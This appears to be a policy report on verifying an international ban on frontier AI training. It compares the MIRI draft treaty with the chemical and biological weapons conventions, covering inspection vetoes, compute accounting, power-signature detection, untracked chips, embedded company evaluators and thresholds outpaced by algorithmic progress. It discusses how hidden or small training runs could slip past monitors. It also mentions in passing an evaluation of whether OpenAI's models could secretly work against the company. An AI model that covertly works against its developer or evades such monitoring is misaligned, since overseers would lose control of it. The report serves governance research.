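| **Declarations** | Twice-yearly reports on many chemical plants | Register of clusters within 120 days, updated at least every 90 days |
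| **Routine checks** | Short visits | Continuous monitoring |
| **Answer to a question** | Within 10 days | Within 5 days |
| **Challenge inspection** | Up to 108 hours from arrival in the country to entry | Access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, at most 20 a year in each country |

The register would list the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, with serial numbers where they exist. Serial numbers make chips easier to track than chemicals. An inspector who finds 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol can't tell whether they are the same 30 tonnes that the company declared last year. Before moving chips, owners would also have to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's approval.

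New chips would be even easier to track, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and three firms produce the high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

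Routine monitoring would be a much bigger job than the OPCW's. Chemical inspectors visit a plant for a few days, whereas the MIRI draft calls for continuous checks in every declared facility, at first by inspectors with physical access to the chips. The draft would reduce the number of sites by moving small clusters into larger data centres, where their owners could use them remotely. Even so, the agency would need far more staff than the OPCW, whose members have trouble paying for about 200 industry inspections a year.

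### Who can block an inspection

The CWC's voting rule makes a challenge inspection very hard to block. Under the MIRI draft, any member of the draft's Executive Council could block one, because the Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The Council's first two members would be the United States and China.

If China suspected that there was an undeclared data centre in Nevada, it could ask the United States for an explanation and get one within five days. If the explanation was unconvincing, China could request an inspection, but the United States could block it by voting no. A third country that suspected either of them would have the same problem. This procedure is much closer to the BWC, with its Security Council veto, than to the treaty the draft names as its model.

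The procedure is strict for countries other than the United States and China. If those two agree that a site in another country looks suspicious, that country's government has one day to allow access. Adding members to the Council would weaken the procedure, since each new member would also get a veto.

The two powers could still check on each other through inspectors in each other's declared facilities, their own intelligence efforts and everything the agency learned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that a treaty could presume a country guilty if it refuses to cooperate with verification. But in the MIRI draft, a veto is a lawful vote, so the accused could block an inspection and still claim to be following the rules. The draft also lets a party use force against a suspected violator, as a last resort, without the Council's prior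 approval, even though an inspection can be vetoed.

The draft could let each power inspect the other on demand. The veto isn't needed to prevent harassment, because the limit of 20 inspections a year would already do that. It is unclear whether either government would sign such a treaty, since the United States backed away from its own proposal for unrestricted missile inspections in the 1980s.

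### What inspectors could observe

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, divide the work of verification into four questions. Did the developer make the declared model in the way it claims? Does the model meet the treaty's requirements? Do the declared jobs account for everything the known data centres did? And does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips? They describe six *layers* of verification that could help to answer these questions:

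| Layer | What it observes | How ready it was in 2025 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | A record of what each chip did | Some versions were common, but not secure enough against a hostile state | Worthless if someone has tampered with the chip |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips | Needed design and testing | Covers only the machines it is attached to |
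| **Power meters and other sensors** | Total activity, compared with declared jobs | Needed new sensors and trusted computers | A reading doesn't reveal a job's purpose |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | What employees know | Could start soon | Silence proves little |
| **Interviews** | Whether employees' accounts agree | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Human sources, communications, computer networks | Already in use | Hard for other countries to check |

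In a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues conclude that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself and that several together would be stronger. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But some layers may fail together. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes the engineers harder for foreign spies to recruit.

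The layers are also designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's ceiling. A system that reliably caught projects of that size might still miss smaller runs that the MIRI draft bans.

Inspectors can narrow the gap by accounting for the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an operator could keep a register of every job, let inspectors check it, and show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 560,000 of them, or nearly 8%, so the operator would have to account for more than 92% of the time to rule out such a run. With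 100,000 chips, it would have to account for more than 99%. An unapproved run just above 10²² operations would take less than 0.1% of the time even in the smaller data centre, and probably no accounting could be that exact.

The register also has to be accurate. Inspectors could check it by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. Today's training methods move far more data between chips than running a text model does, so a group with slow outside connections could still run a model for users but couldn't contribute much to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. The method works only while training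 needs fast connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on ways to spread training across many sites.

### Tests from 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to make these ideas work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. The recording is raw evidence of what the cluster did, and someone still has to compare it with the declaration. The paper does not cover finding undeclared chips.

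Two others are based on electricity use. A training run repeats the same steps, so its power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models whether a meter could pick up that rhythm in a facility that has declared only inference. In the model, training produces the rhythm and inference doesn't, but the power-delivery equipment can sometimes suppress it before it reaches the meter.

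*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that chips draw and compares it with a reference set of declared jobs. The check worked when the set included every declared job, but a missing one caused false alarms. Hidden training, honest training and ordinary non-AI computing also received similar scores. An alarm therefore means the chips are running something outside the reference set, which might be banned training or ordinary computing such as weather forecasting. Inspectors could respond by asking questions, as the OPCW does when trade records don't match.

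All of this assumes that training is the dangerous activity and that running existing models is safe. The MIRI draft says that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. A year later, the assumption looked weaker. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that there was empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, though they were less sure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. If a finished model can do banned research, inspectors can't exempt inference. They have to know what the model is working on, which they can't learn from a power meter.

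### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals give more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as violations require less compute. Outside observers can find most unconcealed facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite. Below that size, detection gets much harder. Concealed facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may well do better.

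This is a serious problem for a ceiling as low as MIRI's. At the speed used above, 10,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half days, and 1,000 would need a little over three weeks, so enforcement would depend on finding small sites. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would be much easier to police, because 10,000 chips would need more than six years to reach it and inspectors could look for large buildings from space. But it would also allow models trained with a thousand times more compute.

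Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings, which is why Scher and Thiergart recommend it. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that already existed when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, though a government could hide a sizeable cluster among them.

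The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to locate and declare their clusters. Those first lists may be incomplete, as Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was. Hidden chips age faster than hidden bombs. The MIRI draft puts the useful life of an AI chip at a few years, so a secret stockpile would gradually lose its value if inspectors controlled all new production. More efficient algorithms would slow that loss by letting the same chips do more.

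AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide through simple methods such as working alongside employees, questioning them and examining the hardware. This is convincing for a company whose offices and data centres the inspectors already know, but much less so for a military programme at an undeclared site.

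### What the monitoring gives away

The trade-off between transparency and security applies even to a modest agreement. Under the one discussed in the August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them but wouldn't cap their size. A rival could still learn from the records how often a developer runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. It could also store the data and learn more later with better software.

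According to a War on the Rocks article, these problems make each other worse. When monitors collect less data, they leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access, which exposes more secrets and gives the other side a reason to refuse. The article proposes filterability, which means separating proof of compliance from all other information.

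The MIRI draft does poorly by this standard. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may pass on only relevant information, but the technical agency must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and the draft explicitly bars it from filtering any of this. The two governments would want the raw evidence because neither would trust the agency to judge it. Every other member would have to accept that both governments receive its declarations unfiltered.

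The draft's list of approved techniques makes filtering harder. A device might be able to count operations and report only whether the total was below the limit. But checking that a developer used no forbidden technique requires examining the training code, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day examine the code and report only whether the developer had complied, but they acknowledge that this would need favourable advances in the technology.

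The draft makes another concession to secrecy by allowing less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. Governments would probably insist on this. But a rival would most expect to find a secret project at these sites, and the automated tools are the least mature part of the system.

Being able to verify a ban doesn't give countries a reason to sign it. War on the Rocks points out that if a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little incentive to accept monitoring that warned its rival. MIRI answers that superintelligence would threaten its builder as much as anyone else. A government that doesn't believe this has much less reason to open its data centres to inspection.

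### What could start now

Most of the technology for these checks isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure monitoring device in under two years and then attach it to existing chips, but that most other methods needed years of research. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to build chips with security features that could withstand a government cheating in secret. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville) dated 1 December 2026, still found the tools unready. David says he isn't an expert and relied heavily on AI agents for his research, but his conclusion agrees with the specialists'.

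Inspectors can do a lot without the new tools if governments give them enough access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it needs a lot of staff and can't by itself provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off far more easily than they can work out what a busy one is doing. The MIRI draft requires owners to power down any chips that the agency can't adequately monitor, and David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let those data centres turn back on. Without them, governments could still check declared sites, but hundreds of millions of people might lose AI services they use every week.

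Governments can use export controls to test some verification tools before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that governments could monitor future AI agreements with methods developed to catch chip smuggling. It rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, but audits of the computing power that cloud companies sell as novel. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a US House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate's defence bill includes a companion version.

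Location tracking would help with an inventory of chips, but it would not reveal what they were computing. It would also give Washington the locations of other countries' chips without giving those countries the locations of America's. A treaty between rivals has to let each side check the other, and researchers have made some progress on this. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on verification methods for countries that distrust each other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that such methods could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

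## Companies as partners or opponents of inspection

Arms control inspectors spend much of their time in private companies. The American chemical industry helped design inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to accept them. Drug and biotechnology companies opposed part of a similar system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Leading AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators in, mostly on terms the companies negotiate themselves.

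### Why the chemical industry helped

In 1997 Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate that his industry had at first shared many of the worries of the Chemical Weapons Convention's critics, including the loss of trade secrets. The association's 193 companies owned more than 90% of American capacity for making basic chemicals. It had run seven full trial inspections at chemical plants and helped write the rules on inspections and confidential business information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House fact sheet meant to win votes for the treaty. Governments also ran trials, and a United Nations list of negotiating papers includes one that Australia submitted in February 1992.

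The American companies also helped develop managed access, the rules that let a site protect its secrets during an inspection. To keep its recipe secret, the imaginary ink company could cover the settings on its mixing equipment, show inspectors how much ink it had made, and let them test a few finished batches for thiodiglycol. The inspectors could then check the company's accounts without learning how to make the ink. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex protects whatever they learn, and OPCW staff must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

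The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies, and more than 90% of them to do little more than fill out a two-page form each year. About 140 would probably face routine inspections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, warned of heavy costs, even for farms that used certain fertilisers or pesticides.

Staying out would also have cost American companies business, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members. The manufacturers' association estimated that $500–600 million of their trade a year would be at risk if the Senate refused to ratify. This was small compared with the industry's $60 billion in exports, but competitors in member countries could have taken that business.

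Reputation mattered as well. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, thought the industry accepted the treaty partly out of "historical guilt" about its past involvement with chemical weapons (Revill, Borrie and Lennane 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Industry's support probably helped, since it weakened the argument that inspections would ruin American business.

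### Why drug companies resisted

The main American associations of drug and biotechnology companies also supported the CWC, so they didn't oppose arms inspections in general. They were more selective about the BWC protocol that diplomats negotiated in the 1990s. In August 2000, members of a drug industry committee and of a scientists' group that favoured verification set out what they agreed on. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, report that both sides accepted yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations. The industry objected to visits that weren't prompted by evidence of a violation, but the scientists thought the protocol couldn't work without such visits.

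The drug industry had a serious argument against inspections, because a plant's trade secret may be a living organism, such as a strain of bacteria that a company has spent years improving. Anyone who obtained a few cells could grow more, whereas a sample of thiodiglycol would reveal almost nothing that a competitor would pay for. A 1999 US bill stated that losing one strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Companies also feared that the public might take a routine visit by weapons inspectors to a vaccine factory as a sign of wrongdoing.

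Drug plants already had to admit health inspectors to check their manufacturing standards. J.P. Robinson, a specialist on chemical and biological weapons, argued that these visits would make it hard to produce weapons there secretly. If he was right, the companies could survive inspections, but they could also ask what more inspectors would add.

To protect secrets, the joint paper suggested that site managers, not government officials, decide what to cover up during a visit, because they know which information is valuable. Companies would also approve declarations about their own plants and comment on proposed inspectors. Some people in the industry were willing to go further. CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections, using the chemical industry as their model.

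The US government cited trade secrets when it rejected the Biological Weapons Convention protocol, but it had put little effort into finding a solution. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, later wrote that the protocol had never been a priority for senior officials, and that US agencies worked out what was wrong with other countries' proposals but didn't develop better ones (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). For chemical weapons, companies had done much of the work of developing better proposals themselves.

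### A ban on something nobody sells

A page kept by the Federation of American Scientists points out that commercial chemical companies don't make chemical weapons. The CWC banned something they didn't sell, which made it much easier for them to support. Drug companies don't sell biological weapons either, but many of them still opposed routine visits. A company has to consider what it might lose through inspections as well as through the ban itself. The chemical industry stood to lose little from either, while the drug industry had nothing to lose from a ban but thought it could lose a lot through inspections.

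A treaty that banned AI models built specifically to design nerve agents would cost the leading AI companies almost nothing in sales. They already pay people to prevent this kind of misuse. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes an Anthropic advertisement for a chemical weapons policy manager with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job.

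Such a ban would put little burden on companies, mainly because it would leave out their ordinary models. If the treaty banned any model capable of giving serious help with a nerve agent, it could cover a general chatbot, and the developer would have to remove the ability or withdraw the product. Inspectors would also want to see how the developer trained the model and how its safeguards work. An AI company would then resemble a drug company, in that it would have no wish to sell the weapon but could lose a lot from an inspection.

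A low ceiling on training compute would cost AI companies far more, because frontier models are their main business. A comparable chemical treaty would have limited how much plastic the industry could make. Companies would lose future products as well as risk their secrets, so they would have much less reason to help inspectors.

AI companies might still prefer a ceiling that applied to everyone over a promise to stop alone. Sofi reports that when Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause, it argued that a company that stops while its competitors continue only loses ground to them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, replied that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. A common rule would remove the fear of being overtaken, but it wouldn't replace the lost sales, which matter a great deal to companies hoping to go public at trillion-dollar valuations.

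Trade restrictions could help, as they did for chemicals. A treaty might forbid members from selling AI chips to countries that refused to join. But American companies design most of the best chips, so this ban would probably put more pressure on other countries than on the United States.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have so far accepted some outside inspection, although there is no international ban for inspectors to verify. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors.

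| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they can see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's closest partnership** | Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | METR can publish it, subject to redactions |
| **OpenAI's first assessments** | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment | Published findings, with limits that vary by assessor |
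| **White House accord** | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company | The accord sets no common testing method | A board committee is responsible for getting the problem fixed |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR partnership on 15 October. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company compares this arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish.

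As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, much as drug companies had feared for their strains. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

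The evidence an evaluator needs can be a trade secret. For example, a new training method might explain why a model has become more dangerous and also be what a competitor wants to know. A company can't protect this kind of secret by hiding it during an inspection, as it might cover a control panel, because the evaluator needs to see it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the first big tests of its partnership with Anthropic, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic let METR disclose this and describe the important redactions.

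METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi summarizes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR cannot make the company slow down in response.

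The assessment is useful to an American reader who trusts METR, even with the redactions. It would be much less useful as proof of compliance with a treaty, because Chinese officials would have to accept the judgement of an American non-profit without seeing most of its best evidence. Anthropic would probably be even less willing to show that evidence to them.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report but needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has financial ties to Anthropic, which will pay for its work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's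 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By contrast, governments pay for the OPCW. The drug industry had asked only to comment on proposed inspectors, whereas AI companies choose their own.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research will put a team of six inside the company for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR will examine a single large training run. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own safety tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

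In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging system, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe OpenAI fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, but the company disputes their account.

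The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but commits them to less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor. If an auditor finds a serious problem and the board does nothing, the government can't use the accord to force the company to act.

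California requires frontier developers to publish their plans for managing risk, New York will add similar obligations in 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 includes audit duties. Domestic audits could produce some of the records and train some of the inspectors that a future treaty would need. But a state law doesn't let another country check anything, so by itself it can't turn a norm-only ban between governments into a verified one.

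### The chemical weapons agency and AI

The OPCW, which has decades of experience with chemical weapons, published a report on AI and the CWC in March 2026. According to Sofi's summary, the agency is concerned that tools that speed up ordinary chemistry could also make harmful chemicals easier to design, the same concern that the drug-discovery experiment raised. It is consulting AI companies and academics and encouraging its members to develop shared norms.

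The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no power over AI developers. It can't require OpenAI to hand over test results on nerve agents or Anthropic to wait for its approval before releasing a model. Its inspectors can enter an American chemical plant because the United States accepted inspections of such plants and passed laws to allow them. The Chemical Weapons Convention does require members to outlaw chemical weapons work by people and companies on their territory, so a developer that knowingly helped someone make sarin could be prosecuted under national law. But the treaty has no declaration forms or routine inspections for AI models.

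A government could change this for its own companies by requiring them to submit their chemical weapons tests to the OPCW, and Sofi argues for mandatory disclosure to an expert body of this kind. The OPCW would need people who understand AI as well as chemistry, but it can barely pay for its existing inspections. It might also meet resistance from ICCA, the chemical industry's world association and the OPCW's oldest industrial partner. ICCA has argued that the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security should be more clearly connected to the Convention, and that the Convention's terms limit what the agency should do to build members' capacity.

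## Keeping the definition of what is banned up to date

The Novichok that killed Dawn Sturgess in 2018 was already banned under the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad prohibition, although it was on none of the convention's lists. Member states took about two more years to list it. An AI ban would probably also combine a broad prohibition with technical limits that inspectors can check, but those limits would go out of date much faster than a list of chemicals.

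### Rules that age and rules that don't

The CWC's general purpose criterion applies equally to mustard gas and to a chemical invented next year. The schedules do need updating, although the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". According to Chemistry World, listing a chemical gives the OPCW the right to monitor its use and the acquisition of its precursors. For Schedule 1 chemicals, this monitoring goes down to the milligram.

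Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out separate procedures for changing different parts of the treaty. To amend the main text, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote in favour, with nobody against, and every government that voted in favour must ratify the change. A government that wanted to weaken the ban itself would therefore have almost no chance. Members can change the schedules through an easier procedure, but they can't use it to change the rules on challenge inspections, presumably because the negotiators saw those rules as part of the bargain and not as a technical detail.

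*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, makes a similar division, but its broad prohibition would do less to cover gaps in the technical limits. The draft forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", which shouldn't go out of date. But it forbids steps toward superintelligence only "as described in this Agreement", and that description relies heavily on technical limits that will become outdated. A small, efficient training run that stayed under every threshold might be allowed even if it brought superintelligence closer, unless the draft's separate restrictions on research covered it. By contrast, a government that makes an unlisted nerve agent for its army is still violating the ban on chemical weapons.

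The draft's definition of AI is broad for the same reason. Its notes say that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for other routes to superintelligence that it didn't cover. The notes also say that the wording may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

### The first change to the schedules

The simplified procedure for changing the CWC's schedules has five steps:

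1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who passes it on to all the others and has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend that members adopt or reject the proposal.
3. Members have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the Council's recommendation stands.
4. If anyone objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the conference sets a different period.

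Even if nobody objects, this can take about a year. Members first used the procedure after the Salisbury poisoning, and two of them did object. The dates come mainly from Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), which reproduces both decisions, and CBW Events (2019) names the objectors:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury |
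| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two families of chemicals |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes its own additions |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the first proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to that recommendation, and Burundi objects to the Council's decision on Russia's proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the first proposal and a revised version of Russia's |
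| 7 June 2020 | Both changes take effect |

The process took 27 months, including more than seven before anyone made a proposal. The objections added about seven more. Russia could delay the first proposal but couldn't veto it, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The conference didn't need to vote. Russia revised its own proposal after talks with the other three governments, and TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list* reports that Russia dropped its objection.

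Some of the new entries describe a basic molecular structure and let several parts of it vary, so a single entry can cover thousands of related chemicals. This keeps the list up to date for longer, but it still has gaps. In August 2020, two months after the changes took effect, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny with a chemical that the OPCW found was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the schedules.

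Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, argues that any list has limits as a way of putting a general prohibition into practice. The CWC's schedules had gone unchanged for 23 years before Novichok agents were added, even though published sources had claimed that Soviet scientists were investigating them. Kelle, who used to work at the OPCW, recommends that its members reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

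### Scientists who advise but don't decide

The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board to help it keep up with chemistry. According to the Board's terms of reference, governments nominate candidates and the Director-General appoints 25 of them, who serve as independent experts. Members can serve two three-year terms. According to the UK government, one British member, Dr Govan, came from the government's defence laboratory and had been the senior scientific adviser for the clean-up after the Salisbury attack.

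The Board reports to the Director-General, who can pass its advice on to governments. According to OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*, the Board also writes a larger report every five years for the treaty's review conference. The Board can't add a chemical to the schedules, and only a member state can formally propose one. After Salisbury, the Director-General asked the Board about new types of nerve agent, and the Board recommended considering whether to change the schedules. Its published response is dated July 2019, months after governments had made their proposals.

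The Board's work on AI has also been slow. In 2018 it recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI, and in 2022 it held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. OPCW (2025) records that the Director-General followed the Board's later advice to set up a temporary working group, which started on 1 January 2025. The group had 15 members from 14 countries, including people from the technology and chemical industries. It held three full meetings, one of them in Shanghai.

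The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations. It recommends that the agency keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. It also suggests using AI to study chemicals related to known weapons agents, including possible production routes that avoid scheduled ingredients. This research could help governments update the schedules before an attack. The group warned that no single assessment could remain sufficient, but its mandate ended in December 2025, three months before the report came out.

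The BWC has no standing scientific body. IAP (2024), a global network of science academies, held a trial meeting of one in Trieste in February 2024. The 38 experts, from 32 countries, discussed AI and called for continuous review. The BWC working group's draft would create a permanent advisory mechanism, but members had not adopted it by early December 2026. Kazakhstan (2024) has gone further by proposing an international agency for biological security, with its own executive council.

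The BWC has no lists or thresholds to revise, so the lack of a scientific body has damaged its definition less than one might expect. The main effect is that members have no shared source of advice on what new technology makes possible and how to detect it. A verified ban needs more upkeep because its inspectors depend on technical limits that someone must update.

### How quickly an AI threshold could become obsolete

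The sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at half their rated speed, and would need around four years to reach its ceiling of 10²⁴. If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, the rate that the draft cites, a model at today's ceiling would need far less compute after three years:

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations

3.7 × 10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.7 million seconds, or about 54 days

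With 8-bit numbers, the run would take 27 days. A sixfold yearly improvement makes a much bigger difference:

| Years from now | Compute needed at 3× a year | Time on 16 chips | Compute needed at 6× a year | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

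At the sixfold rate, training the equivalent of a model at today's ceiling would take fewer than 10²² operations by the third year, which is below the level at which developers have to start reporting. A developer could then train such a model in a week on an unmonitored cluster without telling anyone.

The draft sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, below the level at which its drafters expect models to be dangerous, but a developer could do more with those operations as training methods improve. If methods improved threefold a year for three years, a run at the ceiling would match one of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations with today's methods. At a sixfold yearly rate, it would match one of more than 2 × 10²⁶.

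The treaty's technical body could lower the limits. But after three years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms, it would have to cut the unmonitored limit from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip to keep the original four-year delay. With sixfold annual improvement, the limit would be less than the computing power of one high-end gaming card. The drafters don't want to monitor home computers and doubt that anyone could. This is their main reason for restricting research into better algorithms, since the limits would last longer if those restrictions worked.

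These rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), the source of the draft's threefold figure, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement per year. A sixfold rate is a little above this range, though it would be unwise to rule it out. If AI systems doubled the pace of this research, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold.

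However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain depended on the size of the training run, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If that is right, the table probably exaggerates what someone could do with sixteen chips. It would be a mistake to fix any single rate permanently in a treaty.

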